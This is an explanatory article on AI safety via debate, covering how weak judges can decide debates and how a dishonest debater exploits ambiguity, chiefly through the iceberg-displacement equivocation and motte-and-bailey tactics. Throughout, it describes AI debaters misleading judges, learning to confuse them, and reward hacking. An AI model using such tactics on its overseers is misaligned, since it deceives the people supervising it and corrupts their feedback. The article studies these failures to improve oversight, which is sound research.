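# How judges can decide debates in which one side exploits ambiguity on a factual question

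## Debates between experts before a judge who cannot check the answer

In AI safety research, debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor can neither answer nor check alone. Two expert debaters, usually two copies of one AI model, defend different answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed the method in 2018 to address the problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can keep giving accurate feedback to systems with more knowledge than they have. Because debates run mostly in ordinary language, the debater with the wrong answer can make a claim that has two readings and defend whichever one its opponent is not attacking. Whether a judge can still find the correct answer depends on the rules of the debate and the information available to the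 judge.

### Paying an expert for answers that look good

Suppose a layperson hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. A wrong answer that convinces the layperson earns as much as a correct one, and it may take less work. Over time, the layperson ends up paying for answers that look good to someone who knows no physics, whether or not they are correct.

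AI systems are often trained by judges who may be unable to check their answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful, whether or not it is. For example, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the research, someone who does not understand the science behind a long public policy report cannot give feedback that makes it more correct.

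One way to help the judge is to have a second AI system look for mistakes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, imagine a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second model could point to a flaw in a few lines, which a person could judge quickly. But the criticism may be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so it needs to be criticised too, and so on.

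### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this regress into a game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, and whatever one debater gains, the other loses. The paper suggests giving the judge the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

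"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. A judge who heard only these answers would choose Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, expecting that no further statement would change the judge's mind.

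Nobody lists all the considerations, such as beaches, temperatures or the time of year. The debate follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. The best first move depends on every way the game could continue, which is more than a novice can survey, but the novice can watch two strong players finish one game and count the score. The result is evidence about the first move because both players were trying to win.

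A debater therefore needs to expose only one flaw. In competitive debating between people, judges penalize a speaker who leaves any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. That rule would defeat the purpose here, because the debaters would have to cover the whole tree of arguments. The proposal acknowledges that judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one flaw, and may still believe a debater's emotionally convincing point after that debater's other point has turned out to be misleading.

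The original rules don't require either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experiments instead usually assign an honest debater to defend the correct answer truthfully and a dishonest one to defend a wrong answer with any argument the rules permit. The reasoning is that if the honest debater beats every dishonest one, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater that learned to play optimally would be honest without being told to.

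### Recursion

Many disputes are too large to settle in one exchange, so debate handles them recursively. Each round takes up one disputed sub-claim from the round before, until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers.

There are six primes from 1 to 16, but Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob accepts the first count and disputes the second. Alice then splits the three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes the two. She claims one is in 13 to 14 and the other is in 15 to 16. Bob disputes the claim about 15 to 16, and Alice has to name a number, so she says that 15 is prime. The judge rules against her after checking that 15 is divisible by 3.

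The judge added a few small numbers and tested one for primality. A range of about a million would have taken twenty halvings instead of four, but the judge's last step would have been the same kind of check. Because Alice's total was wrong, at least one half had to be wrong at every division, and Bob could always point to it if he knew which half contained the error.

### Whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute

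The proposal depends on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They call this an empirical matter and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone), both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They also hope that training by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, would come close to such an equilibrium, and that debaters at the equilibrium would be roughly as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

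For debate to work, every lie must have a refutation short enough to fit in the debate, the opponent must be able to find it, and the judge must recognise it as a refutation. A debater with a perfect rebuttal still loses if the judge does not follow it. The formal results supporting the proposal assume ideal debaters and a judge that applies a fixed procedure without error, so they do not show whether human judges can recognise refutations.

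Irving and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that people can judge such debates well. People show belief bias, which means they tend to accept or reject an argument based on what they already believe rather than on whether it is valid. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other's rebuttal may need premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A judge may also be able to check each step of a hundred-statement debate and still lose track of the whole. Some questions require weighing many pieces of weak evidence, and a debate that focuses on one piece may handle them badly. Majority votes among several judges, selection of better judges and training might all help. According to Shah and colleagues, Irving and Amanda Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges who are already above some minimum level of ability. *AI Safety via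 Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that most of its judges sided with the debater whose case contained a cognitive bias.

### What the verdict is for

A verdict selects an answer to the question and provides a training signal for the debaters. For most researchers in the field, training is the main use.

Beth Barnes, who ran debates between human players while at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a debate run only once gives no particular reason to believe the winning answer. The verdict is evidence only if the losing debater played well and raised every relevant criticism, and the hope is that long training on verdicts will produce debaters who do. In the 2018 proposal, a user of the trained system can skip the debate and stop once the debaters have stated their answers. People also don't have to judge every training debate, because a second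 model can learn to predict their verdicts.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses verdicts in this way in a variant of the game. One copy of a model solves a mathematics problem, another copy criticises the solution, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes go to the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, because debate is meant for situations where nobody has them.

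A judge's mistakes therefore matter more in training than in a single debate, where a mistaken verdict produces only one wrong answer. If the judge regularly makes the same mistake, training rewards the dishonest debater and penalises the honest one each time, which makes the winning trick more common. For example, a judge that reliably misses shifts of meaning would train debaters to use them.

### Making a judge weaker than the debaters

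To test any of this, researchers need debaters who are much better than the judge at answering questions whose answers the researchers know. They can arrange this in two ways.

With an information gap, the debaters can see material that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their small experiment, the debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Michael and colleagues gave debaters a science-fiction story and let the judge read only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted.

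In debates with an ability gap, the judge can see the same material as the debaters but is less capable than they are. Barnes had people who knew physics debate physics problems in front of online crowd workers who did not. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of one strong model debate scientific and technological developments. The judges were lay people and models with lower scores on standard benchmarks.

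Hiding the story from the judge and using a weaker model as the judge are both imperfect stand-ins for a person supervising a superhuman system. Shah and colleagues observe that a judge who has not read the story can still reason as well as the debaters, whereas the human supervisor will probably also be worse than the system at reasoning and resisting persuasion. A weak model captures more of that gap, but it may reason so poorly about the arguments that its verdicts are mostly noise. The choice affects the findings. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the null results in the literature come especially from experiments that hide nothing from the judge.

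### Measuring whether judges track correctness

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. If a judge is right 80 per cent of the time after reading debates but would have scored the same without them, the debates did not improve accuracy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures the accuracy of a naive judge, who sees only the question and the candidate answers, and an expert judge, who also sees the full text. The naive judge's accuracy serves as a floor and the expert judge's as a reasonable ceiling. Carro and colleagues get their floor by asking the people who judge the debates for an answer and a confidence rating beforehand.

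Debate also has to beat some simpler way of using an expert. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer, the judge may ask questions, and nobody opposes. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with an expert who argues for the wrong answer exactly half of the time. Khan and colleagues score it by running every question twice and averaging:

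accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy when the expert defends answer 1 + accuracy when the expert defends answer 2)

A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50 per cent, however brilliant the consultant is.

That makes consultancy easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledge about their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They would consider it strong evidence for debate if judges did significantly better with debate than by answering directly. They also test open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use of an AI assistant, which is usually trying to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on evaluators who favour what they already think, bases its experiments on open consultancy.

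Here, a judge tracks correctness if, on questions with known answers, it is more accurate after a debate than it is either alone or with a consultant. Most such measurements use debaters that were not trained on verdicts, a setup Kenton and colleagues accept only as a proxy for using debate in training.

### Claims with one settled meaning

The prime-counting debate came down to whether 15 is prime, a question with only one meaning. Experimenters try to choose questions that are just as clear. Khan and colleagues, for instance, kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. Screening the questions doesn't prevent debaters from writing ambiguous sentences in their arguments.

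The digit experiment suggests that commitments matter. With six pixels, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Naming the digit commits the liar to an answer, but it is harder to establish what a debater means by its words, as another example from Irving and colleagues shows. Two debaters argue about a proof in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Both accept that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can rule against her without knowing any of these terms, because the conclusion follows from the form of the sentences. But the inference is valid only if "unique"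 has the same sense in each line, and a judge who is only matching words cannot tell whether it does.

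## How a debater exploits an ambiguous claim

A debater who changes the meaning of a word between two steps of an argument can defend each step truthfully and still reach a false conclusion. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem in the second half of 2019, when they had people play the debate game and studied how the dishonest side got away with wrong answers. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano et al., 2020) describes what they tried. Its main example is a debate about an iceberg floating in a tub of water.

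### Human debaters and physics puzzles

People stood in for AI systems on both sides. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require conceptual understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise?

The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. It also wanted questions that no single argument could settle, because it was interested in debates that combine several lines of reasoning. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was correct. A question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, didn't meet this requirement. Videos show clearly what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. A few other questions turned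 out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case for a second answer.

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare how accurately the workers answered after reading a debate, after seeing only the question, and after reading one explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But even workers screened for ability rushed the task. The team then brought in better judges, who could interact with the debaters. The debates remained unreliable even when very capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so careless judging cannot explain the failures.

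After this, the team stopped using baselines and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team was looking for a systematic advantage for honesty that was large enough for the players to feel, which a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown. A fixed target was also quicker to check, so the team could change the rules more often. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and wrote new rules to block them.

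The 90 per cent figure was only a target. Barnes and colleagues give examples of the failures but no accuracy rates, and in her interview with Filan, Barnes called "experiments" a slightly strong word for this work. The examples show that a skilled person can use these tricks against able judges, but not how often the tricks succeed. In August 2020 the team was still looking for people to break its rules. Barnes advertised for players who knew physics well and were good at deceiving people, to face trained honest debaters. The team selected the judges through Mechanical Turk, and they would have five minutes to judge the final round.

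### From evasion to ambiguity

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters often avoided committing to anything. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what it meant for the density to vary and then added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. Debaters often repeated the most convincing part of their case instead of narrowing down the disagreement.

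A dishonest debater could also control how the judge approached the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. Honest debaters tended to do badly if they only attacked these claims and didn't present their own case.

In response, the team required each debater to state a few short claims and object to the opponent's claims. One objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last round. This is the same recursion as in the prime-counting game, and it makes it harder for a debater to ignore a question. But it also made ambiguity a serious problem, because a dishonest debater who was forced to defend one particular claim could often interpret it in whatever way was useful at the time.

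Part of the problem was that an argument, including the claim it supported, could run to only 250 characters, which is too short to explain an unfamiliar concept precisely. Recursion also separates a claim from the surrounding argument, which may have been what made its meaning clear. Returning to free text would restore that context but would also let debaters be evasive again. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues still listed as future work a way to let debaters speak more freely without letting them exploit the judge.

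### An argument that no single reading supports

Barnes and colleagues reduce the trick to a short argument for a false conclusion, Y:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

Therefore, Y is true.

The claim X has two reasonable readings. X1 is true but does not imply Y, and X2 implies Y but is false.

| Reading of X | "X is true" | "If X, then Y" |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | correct | incorrect |
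| X2 | incorrect | correct |

The argument fails on either reading, because each row of the table contains an incorrect premise. But each column contains a correct entry, so the dishonest debater can defend whichever premise the honest debater attacks. The dishonest debater claims to have meant X1 if the honest debater denies X, and relies on X2 if the honest debater denies that Y follows.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could point to the half of the range that contained the error. Here, which premise is false depends on what X means. Whichever premise the honest debater attacks, the dishonest debater can choose a meaning of X that makes that premise true and the other one false.

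Objecting to both premises does not solve this, because only one objection goes forward to the next round. The team let the dishonest debater choose which one, to test the rules under unfavourable conditions. The judge can look back at earlier rounds for context but is supposed to decide mainly on the last round.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about primes. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but adding the two counts includes 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the counts can be added, but the second should be one, because only 7 is left. Anyone who can list the primes up to 10 will notice the extra 5, but a judge who does not know the subject has no such list to consult.

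### The iceberg's two displacements

The physics debate is about an iceberg that has an air bubble inside it and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg floats lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. Here, X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

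Illustrative numbers, which do not come from the debate, make the two readings easier to see. Suppose the tub is full to the brim, the ice weighs 900 g and takes up 1,000 cm³, and the bubble adds another 100 cm³, all of it below the waterline. The air weighs little enough to ignore. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and 1 cm³ of fresh water weighs 1 g, so the iceberg displaces 900 cm³. PolarTREC's *How much of an iceberg sticks out of the water?* (2011) does the same calculation for solid ice of this weight and volume, which floats with 900 cm³ under water and 100 cm³ above.

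While the air is inside, the bubble displaces 100 of the 900 cm³ of water and the ice displaces the other 800, which leaves 200 cm³ of ice above the water. Then the air escapes and water from the tub fills the cavity. The ice weighs the same, so the iceberg must still displace 900 cm³, but the bubble no longer contributes. The iceberg therefore sinks until 900 cm³ of ice is under water.

| Volume in cm³ | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
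|---|---|---|
| Ice below the waterline | 800 | 900 |
| Air below the waterline | 100 | 0 |
| Total displacement | 900 | 900 |
| Ice above the waterline | 200 | 100 |

The dishonest debater is right that the iceberg floats lower. But the total displacement does not change, so the water level stays the same and nothing spills.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement rises from 800 to 900 cm³ and X is true. That rise only replaces the lost air, so it does not make the tub overflow. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with the air, an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater switches between these meanings, using the first when the honest debater denies that displacement increases and the second when the honest debater denies that the tub overflows.

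Barnes and colleagues find more readings of the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It might mean the space the ice takes up under water, which is 800 cm³ at the start, or the displacement that the ice's weight causes, which is 900 cm³ because that weight also holds the bubble under water. "Weight" can mean mass times gravity or the downward force the iceberg exerts, which is slightly smaller because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The iceberg also displaces air. Any of these choices could decide whether a sentence about displacement is correct.

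People can also get such a puzzle wrong without equivocating. neorich's forum post *icebergs in baths what happens to water level* describes a version from *Thinking Physics* in which an iceberg with an air bubble melts in a brim-full bath. The book's answer is that the bath stays exactly full. Moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg would change neither its weight nor its displacement, and neither would popping the bubble there. This leaves an ordinary iceberg, which melts into exactly as much water as it displaced. neorich objects that air has weight too, so the trapped air must displace a little water, and the level should drop once the air is gone. The air in a 100 cm³ bubble weighs only about a tenth of a gram. Whatever its merits, the objection uses "displacement" in the same sense throughout, so an honest debater can answer it directly.

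### Equivocation and similar tricks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines the fallacy of equivocation as an argument that exploits an ambiguous term by using it at least twice with different meanings. A familiar example is that life's end is death and life's end is happiness, so death and happiness are the same. "End" means finish in the first premise and purpose in the second. The iceberg argument mentions the increase in displacement only once, but uses it both as a fact about the iceberg and as the reason for the spill.

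Aristotle studied arguments that exploit ambiguity in his *Sophistical Refutations*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that ambiguity makes it harder to check whether an argument is valid. Grammar can make a sentence ambiguous, just as a single word can. "The police were told to stop drinking on campus" can mean that the police were told to stop drinking or that they were told to stop other people from drinking.

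A debater who equivocates need not lie about the subject of the debate. In the iceberg case, the dishonest debater can answer each challenge with a true statement about the water, so a judge who checks that statement finds nothing wrong. The debater may be lying about what they meant earlier, but the judge can't discover that by checking the physics.

Vagueness differs from ambiguity. A vague word has unclear boundaries, so nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap. Debaters could deal with that by agreeing on a number, but agreeing on how many cubic centimetres count as an increase would not settle whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it.

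*Debate update*, a follow-up that Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, lists ambiguity, evasiveness and misleading implications as separate problems with separate remedies. An evasive debater avoids giving a precise answer, while an equivocating debater may answer every question precisely but give answers that are inconsistent with each other.

A debater can also mislead by implication, without changing the meaning of any claim. Suppose the dishonest debater says that the volume of ice under water rises from 800 to 900 cm³ and leaves the judge to infer that the tub overflows. The claim is true, so an honest debater who can object only to individual claims has nothing to object to. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano let the debaters also dispute whether the claims together support the answer. This helps when the claims have fixed meanings, but it does not stop equivocation, because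 the dishonest debater can defend the inference by switching to X2. Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem, because their flaw has a fixed place but neither debater can find it.

Barnes and colleagues compare the ambiguity trick to the motte-and-bailey fallacy. Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, named the motte-and-bailey doctrine after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was pleasant but poorly protected land, and the motte was a dank but strong tower the defenders could retreat to. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim that someone wants to make, and the motte is a duller claim that they defend when critics challenge them. They return to the bold claim once the critics leave.

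In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel objected to calling this a fallacy or a form of equivocation. A doctrine is a body of claims, not an argument, and people can retreat from one claim to another without changing what any word means. Different people can also defend the two parts of the doctrine.

X more closely matches what Shackel calls a Troll's Truism, a statement with one reading that is trivially true and another that is exciting but false. The true reading makes the false one seem credible. For example, someone who says that society constructs morality seems to be making a radical claim until they explain that they only mean people's beliefs about right and wrong. Someone who uses a Troll's Truism retreats from the false reading to the true one when challenged. The dishonest debater in the iceberg case also moves in the opposite direction, from the true reading to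 the false one, when the honest debater attacks the inference. The dishonest debater then only has to show that water would spill if total displacement increased, not that it does increase.

### Why simple remedies fail

Shackel considers diagnosing a motte-and-bailey doctrine "invariably fatal", because people who know the doctrine can then see the shifting fairly easily. Debate judges know the subject less well. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can point out that the opponent first needed the total displacement to increase and now defends only an increase in the displacement of the ice. According to Barnes and colleagues, this reply may sometimes work but does not seem reliable. Their wording of it takes about 220 of the 250 characters that the rules allow for all of a debater's objections in a round. To follow it, the judge has to compare what one phrase meant in two rounds. The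 team expected the problem to become much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

Ruling against anyone who makes an ambiguous claim would also penalize honest debaters, who inevitably make such claims too. An honest debater might argue that the iceberg weighs the same after the air escapes, so its displacement stays the same and no water spills. If "its displacement" refers only to the ice, this is false, because the displacement of the ice rises from 800 to 900 cm³. Unlike the dishonest argument, though, this one has a single reading that makes every step true, which counts the ice and the air together. Dishonest debaters could also exploit the rule by accusing honest ones of ambiguity. Even without such a rule, dishonest debaters in the free-text debates sometimes claimed that an honest question was too poorly specified to answer.

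The other obvious remedy is to ask the opponent what they mean. This works if the ambiguous phrase has only two readings, because the honest debater can then attack the premise that the answer makes false. But if the honest debater has already chosen which premise to attack, the opponent knows which answer is safe. The honest debater therefore has to ask beforehand about every phrase that might matter, and the judge has to read all the questions and answers.

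Debaters have little room to define their terms. The definition "By 'the iceberg's displacement' I mean the total volume of ice and trapped air below the waterline, not the volume of ice alone" takes up about half of the 250 characters available for a claim and all its supporting claims, and it clarifies only one phrase. A definition may also contain words that need defining. If a claim still has two readings when the judge's attention runs out, the dishonest debater can still choose between them. The team therefore had debaters question a copy of the opponent that does not know which premise is under attack, and kept this questioning out of the text the judge has to read.

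## What the judge is asked to decide

Questioning a copy of the opponent gives the honest debater evidence to show the judge, but the judge still has to use it to reach a verdict. The judge's instructions determine whether a debater is penalized for shifting the meaning of a claim. Researchers have asked judges to decide which claims are true, which answer is better, whether a debater has misled them, and how probable each answer is. A debater who equivocates can get past each of these tests under some conditions.

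### True claims and better answers

The simplest instruction is to decide whether a claim is true. Kenton and colleagues used a version of it in one of their prompts for mathematics problems, telling the judge model to ignore persuasive language and rule only on whether the solver's original final answer was correct. The judge also had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result from elsewhere without proving it, since the solver might have made the result up. A numerical answer has one meaning, and the solver cannot change it later.

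Sentences in ordinary language are harder to rule on. Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so the sentence can hardly be true, but calling it false suggests that France has a king with hair. They therefore stopped asking judges whether claims were true. Under their revised rules, a debater poses a subquestion and answers it, the opponent may offer a different answer, and the judge decides which answer is better. If the subquestion is whether the King of France is bald, one debater might say "no" and the other "France has no king". A judge can prefer the second answer without deciding whether the sentence is true, false or neither.

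The same change helps with the iceberg. A judge who has to say whether "the displacement of the iceberg increases" is true must first choose a reading, and the dishonest debater will supply one. A judge who compares answers can instead reward the debater who separates the readings, because that answer is more informative and harder to misread. For example, the dishonest debater might say "yes", while the honest debater says that the ice takes up more space under water but the ice and air together take up the same amount.

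But the dishonest debater can give that answer too. If the debate has narrowed to this subquestion, they can agree with every word and say they meant this all along. The error is then in the inference from displacement to overflow, which the last round does not address. The judge can't detect a change of meaning between rounds by comparing two answers from one round.

### What the question means

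Sometimes the question itself is underspecified, which leaves open which of several answers is correct even if both debaters are honest. Barnes and colleagues noticed this problem in some of their puzzles while constructing arguments for the wrong answers. They hoped that changing the set-up would often leave only one correct answer.

Barnes and Christiano later concluded that even a long explanation of a puzzle might leave some ambiguity. They did not want debates to turn into arguments about definitions, so they added a question-definer, a person who gives final answers to debaters' questions about what the puzzle's wording means. The question-definer sees these questions but never the debate. This person should know about as much physics as the judge and may read other puzzles from the same set to learn which simplifications are usual, but does not see the answer to the puzzle under debate.

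One objection, from neorich, is that the air trapped in an iceberg has weight. A question-definer could settle this without taking up the judge's time by ruling that the puzzle ignores the weight of air. But the question-definer can't decide what the debaters mean by their own words. "The iceberg's displacement" is a phrase from the dishonest debater's argument, so only that debater can say what it meant.

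Other questions have no fixed meaning. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues gives the example "Are viruses alive?" People have dealt with this question by understanding the complications and no longer insisting on a yes or a no, so a judge might reasonably declare a tie. But a tie does not help someone who has to decide which of two actions is right, even if the word "right" is vague. In the same discussion, a member of the team was unsure how to fix the meaning of a debate's main question. The person who asked the question would have to clarify it, but it was unclear whether its meaning could include things the person did not know when asking it.

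In an experiment, the question writer can provide the standard. Michael and colleagues told judges to pick the answer the question writer had marked correct. If the question is ambiguous, the debaters then argue about what the writer had in mind and what mistakes the writer might have made. Even after screening, debaters rated the official answer as totally ambiguous or arguable 10 per cent of the time.

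A system in ordinary use has no answer key, so the right reading of a question depends on the person asking it, including their situation, values and reasons for asking. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may need to ask the judge about these things before committing to answers. They also warn that a debater could use this opportunity to talk the judge into a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests.

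### Catching a debater who misleads

Judges may find it easier to notice deception than to weigh two cases they only half understand. Barnes and colleagues therefore told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. On this assumption, a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they lied or misled, and any claim both debaters accept counts as true.

With this instruction, a judge can rule against a debater who equivocates even without understanding the subject. Suppose the honest debater can quote the opponent saying in one place that "the iceberg" means only the ice and in another that it includes the air. Cross-examination is meant to produce such quotations. The judge can see that the two statements conflict without knowing any physics. The judge assumes that one debater is honest, and it cannot be the one who made both statements, so the other debater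 wins.

The rule about agreed claims is riskier when a sentence has two readings. An honest debater might accept that "the iceberg's displacement increases" because the displacement of the ice does increase. The judge then treats the sentence as settled, and the dishonest debater can use it in the other sense, which the honest debater never accepted, to argue that the tub overflows.

### Why honesty might be the best strategy

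Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that both debaters may be lying. They defend the assumption by its effect on the debaters' incentives, which is a common way to evaluate a judging rule. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies how to choose such a rule when each debater knows it and only wants to win. In one example, a politician hears economists cite countries as evidence and announces that countries with seven letters in their names will count for more. The number of letters is irrelevant to the decision, but the rule favours the economist who has more examples to choose from. This works because the debaters can't change a country's name. If they could meet the criterion by choosing a convenient interpretation, they could win without having the better case.

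The incentive argument for assuming that one debater is honest has these steps:

1. Each debater wants to win and is free to play honestly.
2. Two equally able honest debaters each win half of their debates.
3. Against any dishonest strategy, judges who follow the instruction prefer the honest debater more than half of the time.
4. A debater who faces an honest opponent therefore does worse by being dishonest, because their share of wins drops below half.
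5. If both debaters are dishonest, at least one of them wins no more than half of the time. That debater would win more than half by switching to honesty.

Debate is stable only when both debaters are honest, so honesty is the best play. Judges can therefore decide between two liars however they like without making dishonesty the best play. This argument requires that debaters can choose their answers, as in the original proposal. A debater who is assigned the wrong answer in an experiment has no honest way to win.

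The argument depends on the third step, and telling judges to assume honesty does not make that step true. If equivocation beats honest play in 55 per cent of debates, honesty is not the best strategy. Even if equivocation wins less than half the time on average, honesty may not be the best strategy, because a debater can equivocate selectively. Suppose judges tend to miss equivocation on one question in ten, and on those questions it beats honesty 70 per cent of the time. A debater who equivocates only on those questions will win 52 per cent of debates against a completely honest opponent (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 70).

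Some formal guarantees about debate cover most questions, while others cover every question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Its protocol guarantees that the opponent has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but this reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), honesty is the best policy on each individual question. If the original claim is wrong, the opponent wins with overwhelming probability just by following the protocol honestly. Like the earlier formal results, these theorems do not show whether a person would notice that "the iceberg" has changed its meaning.

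### Debaters who are partly honest

The incentive argument concerns the end of training. Before that, both debaters will probably be somewhat dishonest, and Barnes and colleagues worry that judges may not reliably reward the less dishonest one. If only complete honesty wins more debates, a model that cuts its misleading claims from nine to five wins no more often, and it may never learn to be honest. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* says researchers have done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that improves the model. He expects this to be possible but thinks it might require a lot more human effort and computing power.

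A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues argues that the rule may reward partial honesty after all. If many debates end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more blatantly will usually lose, because their first detectable lie comes sooner. The commenter adds that this depends on how judges treat corrections of irrelevant errors, since a debater who is caught will argue that the point does not matter. Equivocation is harder to demonstrate than a blatant lie, so it might be one of the last forms of dishonesty to disappear.

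Judges also cannot observe whether a debater is sincere. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a model assigned the correct answer may not believe it. A model that believes the wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. In the paper's experiments, models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs. A sincere debater can slip from one meaning of "displacement" to another without noticing. The resulting argument is as bad as a deliberate equivocation, but a judge looking for deception may accept it.

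Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story and a judge cannot always establish whether a debater has lied. Judges still usually decided against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, which led to some wrong verdicts. In some cases a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed the best way to win. An equivocating debater could similarly exploit a rule that punishes lies, by quoting two uses of "its displacement" from an honest opponent and calling the difference a deception. Michael and colleagues still expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve.

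### Asking for probabilities

Instead of a verdict on honesty, Michael and colleagues asked judges how probable each answer was. A judge who cannot tell whether a word has changed its meaning can report 50 per cent and avoid being confidently wrong. They scored judges with this formula:

score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge extended the debate)

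Without extensions, a judge who assigns the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent scores about −0.15, compared with −1 at 50 per cent and about −3.32 at 10 per cent. The scoring rule is strictly proper, so judges maximise their expected score only by reporting what they believe. The penalty for long debates does not change this, because it is the same whatever probability the judge reports.

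Debaters received the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their own answer, so an equivocation can raise a debater's score even if it does not convince the judge. If the judge would give the wrong answer a probability of 10 per cent after a clear debate but 50 per cent after an ambiguous one, the ambiguity raises the dishonest debater's score from −3.32 to −1. The judge has avoided a confident mistake, but a model trained on such scores would still learn to confuse the judge.

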